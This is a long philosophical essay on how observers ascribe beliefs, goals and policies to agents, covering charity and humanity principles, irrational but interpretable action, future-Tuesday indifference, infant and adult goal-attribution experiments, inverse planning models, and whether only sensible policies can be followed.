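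Lewis requires an interpretation to satisfy the constraints only "more or less". When no interpretation satisfies them well, several compromises may be equally good, and there may be no fact about which is right. Lewis suggests that the confused desires of a compulsive thief are an example. But he refuses to believe that two very different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If somebody proved that they could, he would conclude that we had overlooked a constraint. He calls this a creed and doesn't argue for it. The theorems of McGregor and colleagues don't refute it, because they concern only fit with behaviour, and Lewis also requires the agent's beliefs and values to resemble those that a person with the same history would have.

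Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that an individual can be an exception. In one model of pocket calculator, a particular hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In one defective calculator of this model, the state does not have its usual effects. Nobody who studied only that machine would think that the state stored this number, but Lewis says it does, because the state does so in the model generally. Similarly, Karl might desire fame although nothing he does suggests it, because he is in a state that normally works as a desire for fame in human beings. Such exceptions have to be rare, since a state's normal role is what makes it a desire for fame.

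On this view, an individual doesn't have to reach a minimum level of coherence, as long as most members of its kind do. The guard who ignores the reports could be in the same state as other people who want to keep thieves out, and so share their aim. But his supervisor can't observe that state, so her evidence for it is still what he says and does.

### Charity and humanity

Under the simplest form of the principle of charity, an interpreter should ascribe her own beliefs and desires to the agent wherever she can. Richard Grandy proposed an alternative, which he called the principle of humanity, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Under this principle, she should ascribe the attitudes she supposes she would have had in the agent's circumstances.

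The principles of charity and humanity support different interpretations of a guard who locks the north door and hasn't read the reports. His supervisor knows that thieves use the south door, but his predecessor told him that they come from the north. Simple charity favours ascribing to him the true belief that they use the south door, but then locking the north door makes sense only if he has some other aim, such as helping them. Under Davidson's version of charity, the interpreter should also make him "a lover of the good", so she has to choose whether to ascribe a false belief or a bad aim to him. Humanity favours the false belief, because she would have believed the same thing if a predecessor she trusted had told her.

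In practice, defenders of charity make similar allowances. Grüne-Yanoff recounts Davidson's example of a man who mistakes a ketch for a yawl, a sailing boat with its smaller mast in a different place. The man may have poor eyesight, or someone he had reason to trust may have taught him the wrong way to tell them apart. Davidson does not count such an error against the man's rationality. Lewis's preferred form of charity, which takes account of Karl's evidence, is very close to Grandy's principle.

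McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that ascribing beliefs does not require charity. If interpretation guaranteed that people's beliefs were largely true, he says, sceptical worries about the external world could not arise, which he finds absurd. His objection counts against a guarantee of truth, but not against a requirement of coherence. It also has little force against the principle of humanity, which does not guarantee that beliefs are largely true. If somebody had deceived a person all her life, the principle would ascribe to her the false beliefs that anyone else would have formed in her place.

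### Irrational but interpretable

People often reason badly, but others usually still understand them. Grüne-Yanoff discusses an experiment by Peter Wason and Diana Shapiro, who showed people four cards marked A, B, 2 and 3. Each card had a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants had to say which cards they needed to turn over to check whether every card with an A also had an even number. Most chose only the A. They also needed to turn over the 3, because an A on its back would make the statement false.

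A simple explanation is that people readily infer that a card with an A should have an even number, but neglect to infer that a card without an even number should not have an A. This explains their choice by ascribing a gap in their reasoning, and it does not require the gap to be reasonable.

Another of Grüne-Yanoff's examples concerns villages in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In some regions, many mothers never breastfed, and more infants died there. A few women may have followed the custom because their neighbours threatened them. But according to the study he cites, most copied what others did, although they could have observed that fewer infants died elsewhere. Imitation explains their behaviour even if imitating others was not a good way to decide.

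Grüne-Yanoff concludes that an explanation must make an action intelligible but need not make it rational. The observer needs a general rule that leads from the agent's attitudes to the action, and the rule must not permit every conclusion. He illustrates this with "tonk", an invented logical connective whose rules allow one to infer "$p$ tonk $q$" from any statement $p$, and then to infer $q$ from "$p$ tonk $q$". A person who reasoned this way could infer anything from anything, so saying that she did would explain nothing. A person who always makes the same mistake, by contrast, is predictable, and her reasoning can be explained.

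The philosopher Stephen Stich used everyday mistakes to challenge Dennett's claim that interpreters assume rationality. In one example, a boy sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents in change. Stich thought we could ascribe beliefs to the boy without pretending he had calculated correctly. Dennett answered that it is unclear what the boy believes. He may think that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he has handed over 13 cents. Further questions might settle it, but Dennett saw no reason to assume there must be a right answer. He argued that our ordinary descriptions of what people believe break down when their rationality does.

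Dennett's answer is persuasive about the belief behind the error, but much less so about the boy's other beliefs. Nobody doubts that he is selling lemonade on purpose or that he thinks he owes some change. In the card experiment, observers can even describe the error quite precisely. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, notes that Dennett declines to define rationality and says only that it is neither perfect logical consistency nor believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. This makes his claim more plausible, but also makes it hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

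The philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed a standard of minimal rationality. To have beliefs and desires, an agent must make some of the inferences they support, remove some of the inconsistencies among them, and take some of the actions they make appropriate. The standard requires only some of each because no finite agent could manage them all. Suppose a person has beliefs about 100 statements, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. To check with a truth table whether her beliefs are consistent, she would have to consider $2^{100}$ (about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$) combinations. At a billion combinations a second, this would take around 40 trillion years. If having beliefs required perfect consistency, hardly anyone could know that they had any. "Some" is vague, but it still excludes an agent whose supposed beliefs make no difference to what it infers or does.

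### Ascribing a mind without rationality

Datteri argues that ascribing beliefs and desires to a robot is independent of ascribing rationality to it. Suppose somebody says that a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes that its docking station is in the kitchen. To predict its movements, she needs a rule that connects these states to its behaviour. Dennett's rule is that the robot will do whatever is most rational. She could instead assume that when the robot wants to recharge, it turns towards whichever room it believes the station is in. She can use this rule to predict its movements whether or not she considers the robot rational.

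An observer could ascribe a fallacy to a robot. If the robot believes that today is laundry day, and that if today is Friday then it is laundry day, it might always conclude that today is Friday. An observer who knew this could predict the robot's beliefs without approving of its logic. People can also assume that a system acts rationally without ascribing mental states to it. They can say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and that it does so as well as possible, without ascribing desires to it. Datteri therefore holds that Dennett's intentional stance assumes rationality, but that ascribing mental states does not. On this view, questionnaires that ask whether a robot wants something don't show whether people expect it to act rationally.

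Datteri describes how observers can think about a robot, not what would make their ascriptions true. This distinction matters for his suggestion that an observer could assume the robot does the least rational thing given its beliefs and desires. On this assumption, a robot that wants to recharge might always head away from the docking station. Another observer could make the same predictions by saying that the robot wants to avoid the station and acts rationally. If the robot is perverse in everything it does, its behaviour gives no reason to prefer the first description. The fallacy about laundry day is different, because the robot's other inferences and actions can still show what it believes about Fridays.

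Together, these arguments support requiring only that an agent's attitudes have enough orderly connections with its evidence, its acts and one another for an observer to say what they are about. No particular connection has to hold. Hooker (2022), in *Rationality, reasons, and rules*, imagines knowingly turning the wrong way when his only goal is to get home by the quickest route. He calls this "barely intelligible" but admits that people do similar things. Someone may brag to impress a friend while knowing that bragging won't impress her.

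The guard who ignores the reports is like the person who brags. If he telephones the police when he hears breaking glass, checks the windows and is upset after a theft, his supervisor can say that he wants to keep thieves out, even though he locks the wrong door. If all he does about thieves is repeat that he wants to stop them, she has much less reason to believe him.

### A saucer of mud

Now suppose another guard is perfectly coherent but wants the north door locked for its own sake. He does not care about thieves or anyone's approval. He tests the lock every evening and pays for repairs himself. Observers might claim that nobody could correctly ascribe this aim to him, that they could ascribe it but not understand it, or only that they would need unusually strong evidence to ascribe it.

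The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a person who says he wants a saucer of mud. A listener will ask what he wants it for. If he says he doesn't want it for anything, the listener will look for some way it might seem desirable to him. Perhaps it is a symbol, or he enjoys it, or he would like to have something of his own. Anscombe thinks that if he rejects every suggestion and insists that he merely wants it, the word "want" has lost its sense.

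Anscombe's demand is weak in one respect, because the mud only has to seem desirable to the person who wants it, even if it isn't good and the listener doesn't think it is. But she does intend a limit on what we can ascribe, and her example supports one only as long as the man does nothing but talk. Suppose he crosses the city to find mud, pays for it and complains when a shopkeeper gives him clay. His listener may still not see what attracts him, but it would be strange for her to deny that he wants it. With those details, the example supports the claim that we could not understand his aim, but not the claim that we could not ascribe it.

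Warren Quinn describes a man who turns on every radio he sees is off. The man does not want to hear music or news, and he isn't trying to avoid silence. Quinn used the example to argue that a mere disposition to do something gives a person no reason to do it. That conclusion is about justification, so an observer can still ascribe a policy to the man, as Quinn's own description does.

An observer could also test whether the man has an aim or only an urge by offering him two things: a device that keeps every radio in the city switched on, and a pill that would stop him from turning radios on. If he wants radios to be on, he has a reason to accept the device and refuse the pill. If he only feels an urge when he sees a silent radio, he may have no interest in the device and be glad of the pill. But neither choice would prove that he sees anything good about radios being on.

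In *Reasons for Action*, Esterhazy (2013) calls theories "low-brow" if they allow that a person can desire something without judging it good in any way. He argues that such desires could not make conduct rational. On his own "high-brow" view, acting for a reason involves a rule-governed practical commitment, and people always act with some good in view, even when they don't reflect on it. His argument concerns what it takes to act for a reason, so a low-brow theorist can agree that the radio man has no good reason for what he does and still say that he wants to do it.

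### Acting for an apparent good

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an argument that would restrict ascription more directly. He argued that people who act intentionally act for what they take to be reasons, and that a reason for an action is a fact that shows the action has some value, so they believe there is some good in what they do. If Raz is right, an observer who says that the guard locks the north door intentionally must also suppose that the guard sees some good in locking it.

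This would still not require the observer to see any good in it herself. Grüne-Yanoff points out that a person's belief that she has a good reason is a fact about her, which an observer can report without agreeing. He also doubts that agents must regard their own motives as justifying what they do. In his example, Hans has elegant table manners because he wants to appear sophisticated, but he has never noticed this wish. Grüne-Yanoff considers the manners intentional and thinks the wish explains them, but Hans does not use it to justify them to himself. A defender of Raz could answer that Hans probably sees some other good in behaving well at table.

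Michael Stocker and David Velleman deny that people need to see any good in what they want. Stocker describes how depression or despair can leave people with no desire for what they know would be good. He also argues that people can want to do harm because it is harmful. Velleman argues that wanting something means regarding it as something to bring about, which is not the same as regarding it as good. If Satan, who resolves to pursue evil, did so because he thought evil was good in some way, he would be well-meaning but mistaken.

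Defenders of the apparent good can reply that a spiteful person sees something satisfying in spite. This is often true, but if feeling drawn to something is enough to make it seem good, the thesis doesn't rule out any aim. The thesis does rule out some aims if the agent must genuinely believe that what they aim at has value, but then Stocker's cases are hard to dismiss. On either version, the supervisor's failure to see any good in locking the north door doesn't show that the guard lacks that aim.

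Davidson's demand for "a lover of the good" limits how strange an agent's aims can be as a whole. If a creature never seemed to seek food, comfort or company, or to avoid injury, an observer would have little basis for interpreting its behaviour. But she can interpret a guard with one peculiar aim, because his ordinary aims help her work out what he believes.

### Future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Kauppinen's *Rationality as the Rule of Reason* gives a version in which a woman called Cecile must have an operation today or tomorrow. Having it today would cause five minutes of mild pain, and having it tomorrow would cause an hour of agony. Tomorrow is a Tuesday, and she thinks she has no reason to avoid pain on a future Tuesday, so she chooses tomorrow. She knows that when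 Tuesday comes, she will wish she had chosen differently.

By stipulation, none of Cecile's attitudes conflict. Her intention follows from what she believes about her reasons, so she violates no requirement of coherence. Kauppinen and Parfit still consider her irrational. Kauppinen compares her with Anna, who believes she has most reason to choose five minutes of mild pain today, but decides on seven minutes tomorrow. Although Anna goes against her own judgement, Cecile's choice is far more foolish.

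Hooker agrees that such indifference is irrational and compares it to not caring about what happens to oneself in Winnipeg. He considers two explanations of why it is irrational. The person may be drawing an arbitrary line, since nothing about Tuesdays or Winnipeg makes pain matter less, or she may be failing to respond to the reason she has to avoid agony on a Tuesday.

Sharon Street defends people like Cecile, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. In her view, a person's reasons depend on what that person values, so someone with fully coherent values would not be overlooking a reason that existed independently of those values. She suggests that the example seems irrational partly because we picture an ordinary human being, who would have to be confused to think this way. To judge the example fairly, we have to imagine in detail how somebody with such values would plan and live. That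 person would be very strange, but Street denies that they must be making a mistake.

Both sides of this dispute ascribe the indifference to Cecile, since Parfit, Kauppinen and Hooker could not criticise it in her, nor Street defend it, unless she had it. Their disagreement therefore does not support the claim that nobody could ascribe such an attitude. It also leaves open whether we could understand the attitude. We can follow Cecile's reasoning from her belief about Tuesdays to her choice, but that does not explain why Tuesdays should be different.

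An observer would still need more evidence for this attitude than for an ordinary one. If she saw Cecile choose Tuesday once, she should first suspect that the surgeon is better that day. Suppose the observer initially puts the odds against indifference to future Tuesdays at a million to one. Suppose also that each painful choice she observes is 20 times as likely if Cecile is indifferent as it is on any ordinary explanation. After $n$ such choices, the odds in favour of indifference are

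$$\frac{20^n}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

After four choices, the odds are still about six to one against it. After five, they are about three to one in favour, and after six, 64 to one in favour. The calculation treats each choice as independent evidence, so the circumstances have to vary. The observer would learn little more from six operations with the same surgeon, who works only on Tuesdays, than from one. She could change the surgeon, replace the operation with some other source of pain, and offer Cecile the same choice on other days of the week.

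## How people ascribe goals in experiments

Philosophers disagree about how much rationality an observer has to assume when she ascribes a goal, and psychologists have tested how much observers do assume. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed 12-month-old infants an animated shape that reached another shape by jumping over a wall between them. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters took the wall away. In one test event, the shape jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to its target.

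Infants can't say what they expect, so the experimenters timed how long they looked. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* explains that infants who have got used to one event form expectations about similar events, and that researchers read longer looking as a sign that an event violated those expectations. The infants looked longer at the needless jump, although they had been watching jumps all along. If they had just preferred something new, they should have looked longer at the direct path. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe the same pattern in studies of infants aged 6 to 12 months.

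Infants in a control group, who watched a shape that jumped for no reason from the start, did not come to expect the direct path (Sehl, Denison and Friedman, 2025, *Evaluating actions*). The usual explanation is that the first group thought the shape's goal was to reach the other shape and expected it to take the shortest available route, which changed when the wall was removed. The control group had seen a shape ignore the short route, so they had no reason to expect it to take that route later.

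The first group may also have simply found the jump over empty space odd, because they saw it for the first time in the test, while the control infants had already watched one. But oddness does not explain a result in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, where infants aged 6 to 8 months looked longer at a reach that involved moving objects out of the way unnecessarily than at an arm that snaked around an obstacle, which no real arm could do. In a later experiment, 16-month-olds expected an agent facing two identical objects, both of which it could get with ordinary actions, to choose the more accessible one.

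The control result also leaves open whether those infants thought the shape was pursuing a goal inefficiently or had no goal. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* cites research suggesting that inefficiency can stop infants of 7 to 12 months from seeing an action as goal-directed. If so, efficiency affects whether infants ascribe a goal, as well as which goal they ascribe.

Infants can do this without thinking about minds. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Csibra and Gergely contrast two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a desire. They argue that infants begin with the first kind of explanation, which relates an action to its outcome and to the obstacles in the way, and later extend it to beliefs and desires. The shape doesn't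 have to look alive either. In *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999), Csibra, Gergely and colleagues conclude that infants apply a principle about action and don't first have to recognise a person or an animal.

### The lamp and the blanket

Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király extended the idea to imitation in 2002. Infants aged 14 months watched an adult switch on a lamp by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. Her hands were free when 13 of the infants watched, but for the other 14 she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants were given the lamp a week later, nine of the 13 who had seen her with free hands (69 per cent) used their heads, compared with three of the other 14 (21 per cent). All of them also used their hands.

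The experimenters' explanation is that infants assume the adult had a reason for what she did. If she used her head when her hands were free, using the head probably has some advantage. If her hands were full, that explains the odd method, and an infant with free hands has no reason to copy it. On this account, infants look for a way a strange action might make sense, which is roughly what defenders of charity recommend.

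Miriam Beisert, Moritz Daum and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. An adult wrapped in a blanket is an unusual sight, and infants looking at the blanket may miss what she does with her head. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes their replication, which suggested that distraction could account for the original difference. When infants had five minutes to get used to the blanket before the demonstration, the proportion who copied the head action rose to around 70 per cent, SciTechDaily reports, even though the adult's hands were still occupied. Daum argued that if infants reasoned about the adult's constraints, a longer look at the blanket should have made them copy her less.

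This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, particularly as the 2002 result depended on so few infants. Daum also concludes that rational thinking can be ruled out as the reason for selective imitation at this age, but that generalises from one task. In *Rational imitation in 12-month-old infants*, Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues used a task without a blanket. Infants saw an adult make a toy animal reach an endpoint by a particular action, either because a barrier prevented a more straightforward one or by free choice. The researchers concluded that 12-month-olds imitate rationally, but a barrier might also distract an infant. The looking-time studies better support the claim that infants expect efficiency, because they don't depend on what infants choose to copy.

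### Planning in reverse

Researchers can measure adults' judgements more precisely. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) had 16 people watch a small circle move through a maze with goals marked A, B and C. They told participants that the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each letter was to be the goal.

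Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with a model that first works out how an agent would act if it had each goal. Every step has a cost until the agent arrives, so a rational agent takes the shortest route. The model allows for some error by making cheaper routes more likely without making them certain. It then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the route to the goal:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

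The first term on the right is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way in these surroundings. The second is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. Inverse reinforcement learning uses similar calculations.

Suppose the circle goes around the wall even though the wall has a gap. That is a good route to A but a poor one to B, which lies beyond the gap. Say an agent heading to A would take this route with probability 0.2, and one heading to B with probability 0.1. If the two goals seemed equally likely beforehand, A is now twice as likely as B. If the wall has no gap, an agent heading to B would have to go around too, so the same movements don't favour A. Participants' ratings also favoured A more when the wall had a gap.

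### Why goals have to be able to change

Now suppose the circle passes the wall and turns towards B. It may have been heading for B all along by a clumsy route, or it may have started for A and then switched goals. Baker and colleagues tested versions of their model that treat such cases differently, along with a simple rule based only on the last move. The table gives the average correlation between each one's predictions and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

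| What the model assumes | Goal during the movement | Goal at an earlier point | Predicted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the last move was towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best model, because most routes pointed clearly to one goal. It failed when the last move was ambiguous but the earlier route wasn't. After the circle had gone around a wall with a gap, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, while the rule gave them about equal probability. When the circle then stepped towards B, participants rated B more likely, but the fixed-goal model still gave A a higher probability because of the circle's earlier moves.

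A model that allows goals to change can use the whole route as evidence while letting a clear change of direction outweigh the rest. The probability of a goal change can't be too high, for the same reason that the test by Orseau and colleagues needed a penalty for switching goals.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a complete route and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. Models that assume a fixed goal must give the same answer for every point on a route, and they matched people's judgements poorly. The best-fitting probability of a goal change after each step rose from 0.25 to 0.65, so people's assumptions about how stable goals are seem to depend on the task.

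The third experiment shows that allowing for changes of goal can make a model worse at matching people's predictions. In it, 23 people watched a figure travel to one marked goal from different starting points, then predicted its route from a new one. If the figure kept making a detour through the same spot, they expected it to do so again. The model with changeable goals treated each detour as a change of goal, so it did not predict another. The successful model allowed for goals that included stops along the way. Because any path can be explained by adding enough stops, this model gave complicated goals a lower prior probability, which long, repeated detours from different directions could outweigh.

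The fits are close, but the ratings were averaged over small groups at one university, so they don't show that each person carries out the calculation. Participants also knew from the instructions that the figure was an agent and, in the first two experiments, what its possible goals were. The experiments therefore test how people decide which goal an agent has, not whether it has one.

Later work has applied the method outside mazes. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw an agent's first action and judged which of two final arrangements it wanted, or saw the final arrangement and judged which action came first. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.88. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds drawbacks that depend on people's relationships to the usual one of physical effort, and finds that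 a model combining both with the value of the goal best matches people's judgements. For example, if a man walks two miles rather than ask a neighbour he barely knows for a lift, his walk looks inefficient only if the observer ignores how awkward asking would be.

### When the action looks pointless

People sometimes ascribe a goal to an agent even when its actions are plainly inefficient. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, found that when adults see deliberate movements that are not an efficient way to achieve anything else, they infer that the movements themselves are the goal. In one of their comparisons, described in *The role of context in "overimitation"*, adults who saw an agent jump up and down and from side to side were more likely to think that it just wanted to move that way, for instance to dance, than adults who saw the same movements used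 to handle objects.

People also adjust their idea of efficiency to the agent. *Beyond rationality* reports experiments in which observers quickly learned an agent's peculiar way of moving and discounted it when interpreting its actions. Whether they explained an extra movement by a goal depended on how efficient that agent usually was, not on the shortest possible path. For example, if a guard always takes a few steps backwards before he sets off, his supervisor will soon stop looking for a purpose in those steps.

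Sehl and colleagues tested whether children aged three and four approve of efficiency, which is different from expecting it. In each trial, one character walked straight to an object and another took a winding path. Sometimes bushes or boulders blocked every shorter path for the second character. The children then said which character did a better job. A child who cares about efficiency should prefer the direct walker only when the other character could also have gone directly.

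The first experiment, with 80 children, found this. But the needless detours also wavered more than the necessary ones, so the children might have been choosing smoother paths. When the experimenters matched the paths and tested 81 more children, the difference disappeared. Children asked who did a better job mostly chose the direct walker, whether or not the other walker had a choice, and those asked who had more fun mostly chose the walker on the winding path. A third experiment, with 80 children and animated scenes, also failed to reproduce the original result. These results are consistent with the infant studies, since a child can expect someone to take the short way without thinking worse of a person who doesn't. But they suggest that young children do not yet use their expectations of efficiency to judge how well someone acted.

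### Efficient means and worthwhile goals

Almost all these experiments vary how an agent pursues its goal, but not how worthwhile the goal is. Nothing about the letter B makes it worth reaching, and an infant can't know why one shape would have the goal of being next to another. The results support the claim that observers use efficiency of means to ascribe goals, but they are not evidence that the goal has to seem worthwhile.

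The evidence on the second claim is limited and mostly counts against it. Woo and colleagues (*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, 2023) found that 3-month-olds had no prior expectation that a person would reach for objects rather than places. The infants learned which goal a person had after seeing that person reach repeatedly for the same object wherever it was, or to the same place whatever was there. The adults who ascribed the goal of dancing for its own sake didn't need to find any further use for it either.

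Play is another test, because children at play choose goals that serve no obvious purpose. *Subjective functions* (2025) discusses experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz in which children who had to fetch a pencil as part of a game preferred to jump for it. Jumping was a wasteful way to get a pencil, but the children were still efficient at the game they had chosen. In *Exploratory play, rational action, and efficient search*, four- and five-year-olds inferred that someone was playing when they saw an action that broke the usual rules of efficiency.

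A direct test of whether observers require a goal to make sense to them would change only the goal and keep the action equally efficient. Observers might watch one person take the shortest route to a meal and another take an equally short route to Anscombe's saucer of mud. They should need more evidence for the stranger goal, as they would for Cecile's indifference to future Tuesdays. If they still refused to ascribe it after seeing the person go back for mud from many different places, that would suggest they required the goal to make sense. The maze and wall experiments can't distinguish this requirement from ordinary caution about unlikely goals.

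Even a clear result about how people ascribe goals would not settle when they are justified in doing so. The circles and other shapes had no goals, because an experimenter had drawn their paths. Yet Baker and colleagues note that such displays give adults a strong impression of a mind, even when experimenters tell them not to interpret the movements that way. Their correlations measure how closely people's judgements match a model's, not how often either is right about a real agent. Baker and colleagues also suggest that people's model of rational action could be simpler than the way people really plan, as intuitive physics is simpler than the way objects move.

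To find out whether the supervisor's judgements are reliable, experimenters would have to secretly give several guards different goals, let her watch them, and count how often she identified a guard's goal correctly. If she did well, she would have grounds for trusting her judgement about similar guards, but she would still have to ask whether the man at the north door was similar to them.

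## Whether a policy must be sensible to be followed

Suppose a supervisor has a good record of working out what her guards are up to. She might still refuse to credit one of them with a policy she finds pointless, on the grounds that nobody could really be following it. The reasoning behind such a refusal can be set out in four steps:

1. To ascribe a standing policy to an agent is to claim that the agent follows it.
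2. An agent follows a policy only if it can treat the policy's verdicts as reasons to act.
3. An agent can treat a policy's verdicts as reasons only if the policy is sensible.
4. Therefore, only sensible policies can correctly be ascribed.

The argument is valid, so if its premises are true, a supervisor who finds no sense in a policy can stop considering it, whatever the recordings show.

### Having a policy and following it

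The claim that ascribing a policy means saying the agent follows it does not apply to policies in the formal sense, since an electric bolt has one. The claim is nearly right for standing policies, which Bratman defines as general intentions, but an agent can have a standing policy without having acted on it. A guard who decides on Monday to lock the north door at every alarm already has the policy on Wednesday, even if no alarm has sounded. Owens points out that policies differ from habits in this respect, because a person can have a policy of running without ever having run. The guard can also keep the policy but fail to act on it, for example by sleeping through an alarm.

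We can repair the premise by saying that the agent is committed to following the policy. The argument still works, because it is hard to see how anyone could commit to following a policy while thinking they could never treat its verdicts as reasons.

### What it takes to treat a verdict as a reason

The man who runs every lunchtime, even in a shower of rain, is following a resolution. On the account that Owens takes from Bratman and the philosopher Richard Holton, having made that resolution doesn't by itself make running today desirable. He can still get himself to run by reminding himself of it, without asking whether he ought to. The policy is meant to spare him that question, so he gets its benefits only if he isn't thinking about them when he acts.

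An agent can therefore follow a policy without seeing any good in the particular act it requires, as long as he lets the policy settle what he does. But according to Owens, it makes no sense to do something just because it is one's policy while judging that there is nothing to be said for doing it.

But a person can see a reason to follow a policy he thinks is bad. Suppose the guard's employer orders him to lock the north door at every alarm. The guard thinks the order is stupid and would cancel it if he could, but he obeys because he wants to keep his job. He treats each of the policy's verdicts as a reason to act, and he might even go back to check the lock. To follow the policy, he needs some reason to do what it says, but he doesn't need to think that anyone had a good reason to adopt it.

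### Whose lights?

The crucial premise links reasons to sensible policies, and its meaning depends on who judges whether the policy is sensible. Owens's comparison of men who eat sawdust helps distinguish the possible meanings.

Whether behaviour makes sense as something an agent does on purpose depends on how things seem to him, and he can be wrong. One man craves sawdust and eats it, but he doesn't expect to enjoy it or even to relieve the craving. Unknown to him, the sawdust will supply a vitamin he lacks, but this benefit does not make his behaviour intelligible as something he does on purpose. Another man eats sawdust because he wrongly believes it will do him a lot of good. His belief is usually enough to make sense of what he does, even though there is no good reason to do it.

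If "sensible" means sensible to the agent, the premise is therefore close to true, provided we allow for employees who follow rules they would not have chosen. But the conclusion is then only that observers can't correctly ascribe a standing policy to an agent who sees no point in following it. The supervisor can't use this to dismiss the idea that the guard has a policy of locking the north door, because she doesn't yet know what point the guard sees in it.

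If "sensible" means sensible to the observer, the conclusion would let her dismiss the policy, but the premise is false. A guard whose predecessor told him that thieves come from the north can treat "lock the north door" as a reason to act, even though his supervisor knows that locking it achieves nothing. The argument seems to justify the observer's refusal only because it is easy to take "sensible" to mean sensible to the guard in the premise and sensible to the observer in the conclusion.

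### Rules nobody can use, and rules with no use

A policy can be sensible but impossible to follow. "Buy shares on the day of the year when they are cheapest" would make an investor a good deal of money, but she will not know which day that was until the year is over. Suppose a share costs 100 in January and 80 in June. Under the rule, she should buy in June only if the price will not fall further that year, and she cannot tell in June whether it will. Buying at the lowest price can be her goal, but she needs another policy to pursue it, such as buying whenever the price has fallen by a fifth.

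This matters to anyone watching her. Suppose she buys once a year, and for five years in a row she buys on the cheapest day. With about 250 trading days a year, her chance of doing this by picking days at random is

$$\left(\frac{1}{250}\right)^5 \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

An observer should conclude that this was not luck and that she was responding to something she could know at the time, such as a phone call from a friend who manipulates the price. Her perfect conformity to a rule that ordinary investors cannot follow is evidence that she has information they lack.

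A policy can also be followable without being sensible. A man who touches every lamppost he passes can see what his rule requires and follow it without neglecting anything he cares about. He may see a little point in it as a game, even if an observer sees none. If he sees no point in it at all, he resembles Quinn's man with the radios, and we have reason to call what he does a habit or a compulsion. For a rule to be followable, acting on it must not conflict with the agent's own aims. If the man is about to miss a train he badly wants to catch, stopping for lampposts may be irrational by his own standards. But this condition only requires the rule to cohere with his aims, and a pointless rule can easily do that.

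Many epistemologists hold that people should believe only what is true. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object that nobody can use this rule as a guide. To apply it to the belief that it is raining, a person must first decide whether it is raining, and by then she already has a belief about it. One reply is that truth can be the standard for judging beliefs even if people have to pursue it by following another rule, such as believing what the evidence supports. Similarly, the year's lowest price can be the standard for judging the investor's purchases even if she can't use it to choose a day to buy.

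Timothy Williamson raises a difficulty for even simple rules. In his example, someone feels cold at dawn and warms up very gradually until she feels hot at noon. At some point in the morning, he argues, she still feels cold but isn't in a position to know it. If so, she can't always tell what "wear a coat while you feel cold" requires. The man with the lampposts has a similar problem when he meets a bollard with a light on top, which may or may not count as a lamppost. Hardly any policy could be followed if the agent had to be able to know what it required in every possible case, so we should require only that he can usually tell what it requires in the cases he is likely to meet.

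### Wood by the area

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines people who pile timber to varying heights and charge for it by the area of ground each pile covers. They justify their prices by saying, "Of course, if you buy more timber, you must pay more". Their policy is easy to follow, because a seller only has to measure the base and multiply by a fixed rate.

It is harder to see the sense in pricing wood by the area a pile covers. Tripodi (2013), in *Wittgenstein*, compares a pile that covers 3 square feet and is 2 feet high with one that covers 4 square feet and is 1 foot high. The first contains 6 cubic feet of wood and the second only 4, but at one coin per square foot, the sellers charge 3 coins for the first and 4 for the second. If they also buy wood on these terms, a visitor could buy the taller pile for 3 coins, spread it over 6 square feet at a height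 of 1 foot, and sell it back for 6 coins.

Wittgenstein considers showing the sellers their mistake by spreading out one of their small piles. This might persuade them, but they might also reply that the pile is now a lot of wood and costs more. In that case, he thinks we should say that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood".

Wittgenstein was responding to the logician Gottlob Frege, who had imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours and said they would have an unknown kind of madness. Wittgenstein complained that Frege never said what this madness would be like. He tried to describe something of the sort with the wood sellers, and commentators disagree about whether anyone can complete the description.

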